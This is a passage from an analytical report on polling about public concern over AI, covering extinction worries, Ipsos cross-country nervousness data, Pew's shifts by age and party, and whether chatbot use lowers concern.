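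When asked to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked ahead of AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 16% included robots or AI, while 55% included nuclear war. The 4% and 16% aren't comparable, because someone with three choices can add AI as an afterthought. The rankings are roughly comparable, and AI came behind the same four threats in both polls.

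The list also suggests that some expressions of concern mean little. In 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, but in 2025 only 2% put one among the three most likely causes of extinction.

Rethink Priorities' longer series on everyday worry can't be used to track fear of extinction either. In the 2023 poll, worry about AI was much more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss suggested that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of the species, and may feel they can do more about it. Everyday worry could therefore rise without more people expecting AI to kill everyone.

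### Questions that only look alike

Several other polls have asked about AI and human survival, but their questions differ from YouGov's, which headlines can easily obscure. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Treating that figure as an update to YouGov's 45% from the spring would suggest a rise of 28 points in six months.

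Some of that gap comes from people without an opinion. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents fell outside the main answers. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to

45 / (45 + 22 + 16) ≈ 54%,

where 22 and 16 are the percentages who were not very and not at all concerned. The same step raises Quinnipiac's figure only to about 74%. That still leaves 20 points, and the wording probably accounts for much of it, because something that "could potentially threaten" survival is a far weaker claim than something that "will cause the end of the human race".

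Public opinion may also have changed between April and September, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. However, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. More of them were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%). Some of the 73% may therefore have had a war or a terrorist attack in mind, and it isn't obvious how those people would answer YouGov's question.

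In late February 2026, YouGov asked a separate sample how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but it was four points lower than YouGov's result for AI a month later. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming a specific threat may also make people more concerned, as in the 2023 poll.

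Questions about likelihood have the same problem. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, though only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The 27% isn't comparable with the 44% from YouGov's 2023 poll or Elsey and Moss's 22%, because the questions were different and Jain's poll covered only registered voters. The first comparison would suggest a sharp fall in fear, and the second a modest rise.

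Answers about likelihood can be inconsistent even within one poll. Android Central (2025) reported that in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those two groups add up to more than 110%, so over a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. A less intelligent machine could conceivably destroy humanity, but many people probably had not thought about how the two answers fit together.

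### A fall and a recovery

Among the general measures, the share of people in Gallup's polls who see AI as a net harm most resembles YouGov's extinction series. It too fell after 2023 and had almost fully recovered by 2026. Gallup uses a random panel, so the resemblance makes it less likely that YouGov's dip came from a change in its volunteers. But YouGov's figure had started to recover by June 2025, while Gallup's showed no recovery that year.

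The evidence suggests that concern about extinction fell and then recovered, with no lasting plateau after 2023. It may have levelled off since mid-2025, but two readings are too few to tell. These polls can't show whether Americans now think extinction is more likely than they did in 2023. If people had got used to the idea of dangerous AI, that could explain why fewer were concerned in 2024, but not why concern came back.

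## Did other countries show the same pattern?

Other countries showed broadly the same pattern. In every country that Ipsos has tracked from the start, nervousness about AI rose between late 2021 and mid-2023, and the average for those countries has hardly moved since. Individual countries have been less steady, and nervousness clearly rose in a few after 2023.

Most of the evidence comes from the Ipsos AI Monitor, an online survey that covered 28 countries in its first edition and 32 in its latest. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" and, since 2023, whether the same products make them excited. People answer the two questions separately, so a rise in excitement can't mask a rise in nervousness, as it can on Pew's question. But the nervousness question is about products, so someone may agree because she fears a chatbot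 will leak her medical details, without having thought about mass unemployment.

### A rise in every country

Ipsos ran the first of the five surveys in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and published the results in *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022). The table compares those results for selected countries with results from mid-2023 and from Ipsos (2024) and Ipsos (2025). The bottom row is the average for the 24 countries with comparable figures from all five surveys, including the 2026 one.

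| Share agreeing that AI products make them nervous | Nov–Dec 2021 | Mid-2023 | Apr–May 2024 | Mar–Apr 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Britain | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 64% | 67% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 49% | 50% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 44% | 46% |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | 43% | 44% |
| Hungary | 31% | 46% | 44% | 55% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% |
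| Chile | 36% | 54% | 51% | 60% |
| Colombia | 39% | 45% | 48% | 56% |
| South Africa | 52% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| Türkiye | 48% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Average of 24 countries | 39% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nervousness rose in all 24 countries between the first two surveys. The rises ranged from one point in South Africa to 24 in Italy, and Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* put the average at 12. The smallest rises could be due to chance, but all 24 countries would almost never move in the same direction by chance.

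The rise was probably real, although a change in who took the survey could also have raised the figure everywhere. Such a change should have shifted answers to the other questions too, but they barely moved. The average share of people who said they understood what AI is went from 64% to 67%, and the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products went from 52% to 54%. Pew also found a jump in the United States, using a random sample.

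The first two Ipsos surveys were about 18 months apart, which is too long to tie the rise to any one release. Pew's surveys narrow the period for Americans, whose concern hardly changed between November 2021 and December 2022. Ipsos has no data from between its two surveys to do the same for the other countries. Still, a rise this widespread is hard to explain by American politics or news alone.

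### After 2023, countries went different ways

The 24-country average was 50% again in 2026, about where it had been in 2023. The United States stayed at 63% or 64% in all four surveys from 2023 onwards. This is consistent with the plateau Pew found, although Ipsos asked a different question and used a different kind of sample. Britain drifted down from 65% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) put it at 62% the following year.

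Elsewhere, nervousness changed more in individual countries than the average suggests. Between 2023 and 2025, it rose in 11 of the 24 countries, fell in seven and stayed the same in six. Ipsos interviewed about 750 people per country on average. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and a difference between two such surveys would have to exceed about 5 points to be statistically significant. The rises of 11 points in Colombia and nine in Hungary are well above that. The six-point rises in Chile, Japan and Mexico and the six-point falls in Italy and South Africa are less certain, because some samples were smaller than 750 and about one of the 24 countries would be expected to pass the threshold by chance.

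Türkiye's share rose to 58% in 2025 and fell to 48% in 2026, the same as in 2021. Swings like this make it risky to read too much into a single country's figures.

The average of 24 countries is much more precise than any one country's result, because errors in separate samples partly cancel out. With a margin of 3.6 points in each country, the margin for the average is

3.6 / √24 ≈ 0.7 points,

and the threshold for a difference between two such averages is 0.7 × √2, or about one point. The two-point rise from 2024 to 2025 was therefore larger than sampling error would usually produce, even though it was tiny beside the earlier jump.

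After that rise, Ipsos called nervousness "mostly flat", whereas the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI by Stanford University's institute HAI, said it was growing. The rise had disappeared by the next survey, so Ipsos's description has held up better.

In 2024, Ipsos asked whether nervousness about AI had peaked as people grew comfortable with it, or had reached a plateau from which it could still rise. Two years later, average nervousness had neither fallen much nor risen, which fits a plateau better than a peak.

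### Problems with the global average

Ipsos's published global average covers whichever countries took part in a given survey. It rose from 39% in the first survey to 52% in the second, followed by 50%, 53% and then 50% in 2026. The initial 13-point rise was one point larger than the rise among countries that were in both of those surveys, because the list of participating countries had changed.

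Changes in which countries are included sometimes cancel out. The 2025 survey report left out China, where 34% had been nervous the year before, and New Zealand, where 66% had been, so the average barely changed. Stanford HAI used unpublished Ipsos data for China and gave the 2025 average as 52% instead of 53%. Adding one country at around China's 2024 level would account for the difference.

The average also gives each country equal weight, so Hungary counts for as much as India. Ipsos says the figure isn't meant to suggest a total result for the world.

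The online samples are a bigger problem in poorer countries. In its first report, Ipsos warned that its respondents in 12 of the 28 countries, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa, tended to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Results from such samples may describe city professionals better than everyone else. The measured trend can also be wrong, because the online population changes as more people get internet access.

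These results can be hard to interpret. In India, the share of nervous respondents was 53% in 2021, 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The 2026 report left India's earlier figures blank, presumably because Ipsos didn't consider them comparable, and for that reason the 24-country average excludes India.

There is little other research on this question. Dreksler and colleagues' review concentrated on North America and Europe, and described the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in AI surveys. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that across the 25 countries it covered, more people were concerned than excited about AI in spring 2025. This is a single reading, so it can't show whether concern was rising. Ipsos found nervousness and excitement almost level that spring, at 53% and 52%, but it asked a different question in a different set of countries.

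### In Britain, excitement fell while nervousness stayed level

In Britain, reported nervousness about AI has been stable since 2023, but excitement has fallen. The share of Britons who said AI products made them excited fell from 42% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, 37% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. The eight-point drop from 2025 to 2026 is more than sampling error would usually produce. Ipsos reported that the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% to 38% between 2023 and 2026.

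People can evidently lose enthusiasm for AI without becoming more nervous about it. The same change might have looked like rising concern on a question like Pew's, which weighs the two feelings against each other. Excitement did not fall this way in the United States between 2023 and 2025, when the share of people who were excited went from 36% to 38%. The average across all the countries surveyed fell from 54% in 2023 to 51% in 2026, but the list of countries changed, so the three-point fall is hard to interpret.

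In 2026, 56% of Britons expected AI to make the job market worse, but only 22% of British workers thought it likely that AI would replace their own job within five years. The international average for the second question was 36% in 2024, 37% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. Workers' expectations for their own jobs have therefore been about as flat internationally as they were in YouGov's American polls.

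People outside Britain were also more pessimistic about their country's job market than about their own jobs. Across the 30 countries in the 2025 survey, 35% thought AI would make their country's job market worse, but only 16% thought it would make their own job worse, and 38% expected their own job to improve.

A separate YouGov series asks Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and by February 2022 the share had risen only to 7%. YouGov (2023) found that it had reached 17% by mid-2023. AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose over those 15 months.

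This series starts before the boom, unlike YouGov's American polls on extinction by AI. In Britain, at least, the idea that AI threatens humanity was rare and fairly stable for six years, then spread quickly. The timing matches the rise in nervousness that Ipsos measured, from 50% to 65%.

But the share of Britons who expected human extinction in their lifetimes stayed at around one in ten. Some people seem to have moved AI up their list of dangers without thinking that the overall danger had grown. AI also remained far behind nuclear war, which 55% chose. When YouGov asked what came to mind first about AI, 17% thought of an apocalypse and 52% of everyday matters such as jobs.

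Britons' views on what their government should do changed more. In 2023, 64% said it should be making realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% a year earlier and 27% in 2016. The survey can't show whether these fears later levelled off, because it was taken at the end of the rise. It also coincided with news coverage of a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

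### Did nervousness fall where people used AI most?

If using AI made people calmer, nervousness should have fallen in the countries where use spread fastest. There are few comparable figures on how fast use grew in each country, so the best available test is how much people use AI at work. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees said they used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly. In most North American and European countries, about half did.

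China fits the idea that use and calm go together. Employees there use AI heavily, and only 34% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents were nervous in 2024. But only 30% were nervous in late 2021, before ChatGPT, so widespread use of chatbots can't be the original reason. India doesn't fit, because its employees are also among the heaviest users, yet Stanford HAI noted that nervousness there rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country. The rise might partly reflect a change in the sample, but it isn't evidence that use had calmed people down.

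Japan's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. It had the lowest nervousness of the 30 countries in 2025, at 29%, and also the smallest share of people who said they understood AI well, at 41%. Perhaps many Japanese respondents hadn't thought about AI enough to be nervous. They may also be more reluctant than people elsewhere to agree with strong survey statements, or the Japanese word for "nervous" may be stronger or milder than the English one.

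Even the ranking of countries by use is uncertain. In the Melbourne survey, workers in several emerging economies reported using AI more than workers in rich countries did. But Stanford HAI pointed out that in data on whole populations, AI use rises with income per head. One likely reason for the difference is that the survey was online and, in places like Nigeria, reached mostly urban and well-educated people. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore find that people in countries with heavier AI use are less nervous about AI, or more nervous.

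Better data on use would still leave the main difficulty, which is that national averages don't show whether the people who use AI are the ones who are calm. Suppose that 80% of people in one country use AI, and that 40% of users and 20% of non-users are nervous. Its average is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%.

In a second country, half the people use AI. There, 70% of users and 50% of non-users are nervous, or 60% overall. A much smaller share of people are nervous in the country with more users, yet in both countries the share is 20 points higher among users than among non-users.

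Something other than use would have to explain why the first country is calmer. Ipsos found that having an older population wasn't the main reason some countries were more nervous. It noted that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and that people in the most enthusiastic countries tended to expect AI to help their economies. Trust doesn't explain everything either, since people in Singapore were more likely than people in Japan both to trust their government on AI (81% to 32%) and to be nervous (58% to 29%).

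The causation could also run the other way, because people who aren't nervous about AI are presumably quicker to start using it. A country where few people were nervous about AI in 2021 might therefore have high use and low nervousness in 2025 even if using AI had changed nobody's mind.

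## Could the flat averages be hiding movement?

Some of the flat averages do hide movement. Pew Research Center's national figure has hardly changed since 2023, but young adults have become much more concerned about AI and people aged 50 to 64 much less concerned. Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in their level of concern. An average that stays flat because groups move in different directions reflects a composition effect. The design of the questions, changes in wording and samples, and a possible ceiling on concern seem to matter less.

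### Young adults and people over 50

The table gives the share of each age group who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
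| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

In the 2023 jump, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Over the next three years, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, who went from nearly the most concerned group to the least. Concern in the other two groups changed by only two or three points.

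Roughly 20% of US adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 23% are older. Multiplying each group's change since 2023 by its share of the population gives its effect on the national figure:

(0.20 × 13) + (0.33 × 3) − (0.24 × 12) − (0.23 × 2) ≈ 0.25 points.

The two large changes almost exactly cancel out, but neither would have moved the average very far on its own. If people aged 50 to 64 had stayed at 59%, the national figure would have risen by about three points since 2023, compared with the 14-point jump.

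Changes within age groups are harder to distinguish from chance because each group is smaller than the full sample. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), which gives results from a random panel, 213 of 1,320 respondents were under 30. The same proportion of Pew's 2026 sample would be about 560 people, with a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. A change between two groups of that size would have to exceed about 6.4 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the rise among young adults is twice that. A typical sample includes more people aged 50 to 64, so the fall in that group is also far too large to be due to chance.

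The people in each age group change between surveys. About a quarter of the adults under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. If the rest had stayed at 42%, about 94% of these newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group up to 55%. That is hard to believe, which means many people who were already adults must have changed their minds. Ageing explains a little of the fall in the 50–64 group, because people who were in their late forties in 2023, and were less concerned, replaced people who were then in their early sixties. If concern had stayed at 2023 levels, this would have lowered the group's figure by only about two points.

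Gallup found a very similar change among young adults when it asked whether AI does more harm than good. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who said it does was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's youngest group also dipped by three points in 2024 and then rose sharply twice. Since the two pollsters use separate random panels and different questions, an unrepresentative sample is very unlikely to explain the pattern.

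Older adults moved differently in the two surveys. Bentley-Gallup (2025) attributed the national fall after 2023 mainly to adults over 30. If people under 30 are a fifth of the population, Gallup's figures imply that about 43% of those 30 and older saw net harm in 2023, 32% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. The national figure was 31% in both 2024 and 2025, even though the share among people under 30 rose nine points. The eight-point national rise in 2026 was much broader, and young adults accounted for only about two points of it.

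On jobs, pessimism rose in every age group, so the average rose too. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30 in Pew's surveys. It rose by eight points among those aged 30 to 49, three among those aged 50 to 64 and five among those 65 and older. Adults under 30 were less pessimistic than the two middle groups in 2024 but had caught up by 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they were also the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves.

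### How the parties changed places

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, divided Pew's respondents by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, which implies a 2023 figure of about 59%. By 2026, Democrats were the more concerned group, at 56% compared with 49% of Republicans, according to Roser.

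The two parties are close enough in size that a simple average is a fair guide to the national figure. It was

(46 + 59) / 2 = 52.5% in 2023 and (56 + 49) / 2 = 52.5% in 2026.

If nobody changed party, at least ten in every hundred adults must have changed their answer, five in each direction, which left the average unchanged. That is large compared with a national increase of 14 points.

Most of the fall in Republican concern probably came from people who stayed in the party. Some people do change party, and if worried Republicans had stopped calling themselves Republicans, the party's figure would have fallen without anyone thinking differently about AI. But for departures to explain the whole fall from 59% to 49%, about a fifth of all Republicans would have had to leave, all of them more concerned than excited about AI.

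Some of the change may have more to do with who governs than with AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but had diverged by 2026, under an administration that promotes AI and favours deregulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The change of government can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president.

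The rises among Democrats and young adults also overlap, because young adults lean Democratic. Adding the two together would exaggerate how much opinion has moved.

### One answer for two feelings

Pew's question can miss a joint rise in concern and excitement, because people who become more concerned and more excited can keep choosing the middle answer. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. If pollsters repeated these separate questions over several years, the results would show any joint rise.

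Ipsos has asked about excitement and nervousness separately, though with an opt-in sample and questions about AI products. Neither feeling grew much among its American respondents between 2023 and 2025. These results show no sign that both feelings grew and cancelled each other out on Pew's question, at least for the country as a whole.

The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 is more ambiguous. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8% between 2023 and 2026, so nearly all of the 12-point fall in concern must have gone to the middle answer. A 58-year-old who found a chatbot useful might have switched to that answer while worrying as much as before. This age group was also no less likely than before to expect job losses. Among adults under 30, excitement fell from 17% to 11% as concern rose, which is much easier to interpret as a turn against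 AI.

Pew's question also misses changes in how strongly people feel. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 42% somewhat concerned. If everyone in the second group became very concerned, the total would still be 80%. The party results show how a total can hide differences in strength. Democrats and Republicans were 11 points apart on being concerned at all (89% and 78%), but 21 points apart on being very concerned (49% and 28%). In September, YouGov likewise found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

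Trend questions with graded answers, which should reveal any unnoticed growth in strong concern during the plateau, show little sign of it up to early 2025. On Rethink Priorities' scale of everyday worry, the combined share choosing the top two answers, "a lot" and "nearly all the time", went from 14% in mid-2024 to about 15% in early 2025. The share of YouGov's respondents who were very concerned about human extinction was lower in March 2025 than in April 2023, but had recovered by spring 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 8% of employed people were very concerned in 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 6% in 2025 and 10% in 2026. Despite the later rises, neither of these last two shares is clearly above its 2023 level.

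Results also depend on whether a survey offers a middle answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asks about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years, and offers a middle answer with graded answers on either side. The table compares it with four other random-sample surveys from 2026.

| Survey and subject | Negative | Middle | Positive | Strongest negative answer |
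|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June: feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | No grades |
| Gallup, May: harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% | No grades |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March: impact on the US | 42% | 32% | 17% | 22% "very negative" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March: harm or good in daily life | 55% | No middle answer | 34% | No grades |
| ABC News, October: good or bad for society | 57% | No middle answer | 42% | 17% "extremely bad" |

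The comparison is rough because the questions cover different subjects, but the positive share is far lower in the surveys with a middle answer, while the negative share is only somewhat lower. Many people who choose the middle answer are probably mild optimists who would say AI is good if they had to choose. They could become mild pessimists and still choose the middle answer, whereas on Quinnipiac's question they would have to switch from a positive answer to a negative one.

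The share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55% on Quinnipiac's question between April 2025 and March 2026, while Pew's figure rose by only two points over a similar period. Pew's middle answer is not enough to explain this difference, because a negative share can rise even when a question offers a middle answer. Gallup's figure rose by eight points that year, and more people choose the middle answer on Gallup's question than on Pew's. Some of Quinnipiac's rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% and the share expecting more good fell by only four points.

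### Changes in wording and samples

Pew changed its wording before the plateau. In 2021, as Pew Research Center (2026) notes, the question began by describing AI programs as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, for instance recognizing speech or pictures". These fairly harmless examples may have made AI sound less threatening than the term alone did in later surveys. If the description lowered the 2021 figure by five points, true concern fell by about four points in 2022, while the published figure rose by one. The description could equally have raised concern, because learning to do human tasks may sound like taking human jobs.

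Pew has kept the same wording since December 2022, so the earlier change in wording matters mainly for comparisons that begin in 2021. Roser, for example, notes that negative views outnumbered positive ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The new wording may account for a little of that increase, but the ratio was already 52 to 10 in 2023, so nearly all of the increase had happened by then.

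Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) describes surveys from 2020, 2024 and 2026 that asked a different question. People chose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks to their quality of life from job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data. The report says the share choosing risk rose between 2020 and 2026. Much of that rise could have happened in 2023, before the second survey, so the result is compatible with a plateau after 2023.

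Differences between samples are a bigger worry for one of the flat series. In YouGov's opt-in panel, workers' fear of losing their job, hours or pay to AI stayed level from 2023 to 2026. Quinnipiac, which telephones random numbers, found that the share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in 2023, 21% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. The margin of error for employed respondents was 4.3 points in 2026. If it was similar in 2025, the nine-point rise between those years is clearly larger than chance would explain.

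The questions differ, and a worker may expect shorter hours without thinking the job will become obsolete. But YouGov's figure hardly moved over the same period, so workers' fear for their own jobs may be less stable than its series suggests. Workers who join online panels may have settled their views early, while other workers were still forming theirs.

The samples also disagree about young people. In a YouGov survey reported by CBS News (2026) in May, younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. Quinnipiac had found the opposite in March, with 81% of adults born from 1997 onwards expecting fewer job opportunities, more than in any older generation. In Pew's June survey, adults under 30 were about level with people aged 30 to 64 and ten points above the oldest group. The Quinnipiac and Pew results deserve more weight here because they come from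 random samples, and opt-in samples tend to be least accurate for adults under 30.

### Had concern already reached a ceiling?

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people already give the highest answer that the results can't rise much further. Pew's figure was 52%, far below the arithmetical maximum of 100%.

A simple model can check this. Suppose worry follows a bell curve across the population, and people call themselves concerned once their worry passes a fixed point. If everyone's worry then rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share who are concerned rises by about four points if it starts at 52%, less than three if it starts at 80%, and less than two if it starts at 90%. The share is most sensitive to changes in worry when it is near half, as Pew's has been since 2023. In this model, another shift as large as the one in 2023 would have raised Pew's figure to about 66%.

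Quinnipiac's figure of 80% has less room to rise. If that poll repeats the question, the share who are very concerned will probably be more useful to track, because it was 38% and could rise much further.

Concern could also have reached a different kind of ceiling, if only about half of Americans are open to worrying about AI and nearly all of them were already worried by the summer of 2023. Gallup's rise from 31% to 39% doesn't rule this out, because it only returned the figure to its earlier level. But several other figures rose beyond their earlier levels, including some that started above 52%. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% within a year, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Gallup's figure for fewer jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79%.

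Those questions are about expected harm, and people's concern could reach a limit before their expectations do. Comparing age groups on Pew's own question helps test whether concern has hit a ceiling. Adults under 30 had the most room to become more concerned, and their concern rose the most, as a ceiling would predict. But concern among people aged 30 to 49 started only six points higher and barely moved, and a ceiling can't explain why concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points. Concern in the oldest group has stayed between 56% and 61% since 2023, so that group is the most likely to have reached a limit, but its concern could also have stayed level because nothing happened to worry people in it further.

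### How much of the plateau survives?

The levelling off had two stages. In the first, from August 2023 to August 2024, concern fell by one to three points in all four of Pew's age groups, so the flat national figure described adults of all ages fairly well, and the sharp rise really had ended.

After August 2024, the average hid opposite changes in two age groups. By June 2026, concern had risen by 16 points among people under 30 and fallen by nine points among those aged 50 to 64. It was still fairly flat among people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over, who together make up more than half of adults. People growing used to AI or tired of hearing about it could fairly easily explain the first year, but an explanation of the next two years must also account for the rise among people under 30 and the fall among those aged 50 to 64.

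## Did people get used to AI by using it?

Many people have got used to AI tools, but there is little evidence that using them has made people less worried about what AI will do to society. Regular users are far more optimistic than people who never use AI, but this may be because optimists started using it sooner. Even if using AI caused the whole difference, too few people have started using it since 2023 to offset a large rise in concern.

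Habituation means that people respond less strongly to something after meeting it repeatedly without harm. It would explain the plateau if people who used chatbots without anything bad happening came to find them as ordinary as search engines after a few months, and then began to think AI was less risky than they had feared. As more people went through this, their growing calm would also have to offset whatever alarm the newest models caused, keeping average concern flat. There is good evidence that AI has become familiar, but much less evidence that familiarity has reduced worry.

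### Why familiar risks may seem smaller

The idea that familiar risks seem smaller comes in large part from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summarised his research in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles, on characteristics like how new and how controllable they were. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding ratings that rise and fall together, to reduce more than 50,000 ratings to a few factors.

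One factor was dread, which is high for hazards that people feel they can't control and that could kill many people at once. Another was how unknown a hazard seemed. Hazards seem more unknown when they are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low on both.

Daily use of a chatbot should make AI seem less unknown, but it has no obvious effect on dread. That limits how much getting used to AI can reduce concern, because Slovic found that how risky people thought a hazard was, and how strictly they wanted it regulated, were much more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity. A chatbot's help with a tax form doesn't address someone's fear that AI will put millions of people out of work.

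Slovic also compared different hazards. People may judge bicycles less risky than reactors partly because bicycles are familiar, but that doesn't prove any one technology seems safer as it spreads.

Years of uneventful operation evidently didn't make Americans indifferent to the risk of nuclear power. For most of the 1970s, as dozens of reactors came into service, supporters of building more plants clearly outnumbered opponents in American polls. Support fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and during the 1980s opponents became more numerous than supporters. Slovic pointed out that the accident killed nobody and still had enormous consequences for the industry. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because people lived alongside reactors but didn't use them directly, as they do AI.

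### Concern did not fall as use rose

AI use has spread quickly in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the true increase may be more than 16 points.

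About a quarter of adults used chatbots daily in 2026, and 4% said they used them almost constantly. Some people who avoid chatbots still come across AI, since 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker* described the winter of 2025–26 as "a moment of normalization", when people no longer saw AI tools mainly as experiments.

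The table sets the share of Americans who use ChatGPT beside Pew's and Gallup's main measures of concern.

| Year | Use ChatGPT (Gottfried and colleagues) | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | More harm than good (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 39% |

Pew Research Center's flat figures fit the idea that people got used to AI by using it, because growing use could have held down concern that would otherwise have risen. Gallup's figures fit it badly, because its harm figure fell nine points in the year when ChatGPT use grew five points, and rose eight points in the year when use grew ten. If using AI calmed people, something else must have outweighed that effect by 2026.

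In late 2023, Ipsos' *Some of Americans' concerns about AI are waning* reported that Americans had become less nervous about AI since July and more likely to see its benefits, "perhaps" because people were getting used to having the tools in their lives. But Ipsos was comparing its international survey from July with its regular American consumer poll, so some of the change may have come from switching surveys. When Ipsos repeated the international survey in spring 2024, Americans were about as nervous as in mid-2023, so any easing had either not lasted or never happened.

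### Users are more optimistic than non-users

People who use AI regularly seem less worried about it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one. These users were about a third of the sample, and the published totals imply that among everyone else, about 14% expected a positive effect and 56% a negative one.

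Surveys of a randomly selected panel give a similar result. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed American adults in April, August and November 2025 for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The table groups people by how often they used AI in their personal lives and shows how each group expected it to change American society over the next 20 years.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults, April | Share of adults, November | Expected a better society, August | Expected a worse society, August |
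|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 21% | 59% | 34% |
| Weekly | 12% | 16% | 55% | 40% |
| Occasionally | 23% | 26% | 37% | 57% |
| Never | 51% | 38% | 20% | 61% |

The gap was still there in November, when 31% of daily users and 65% of non-users expected AI to make society worse. The gap in trust was even wider, with 80% of daily users and 20% of non-users reporting at least some trust in the information AI provides. NORC concluded that use and trust reinforce each other.

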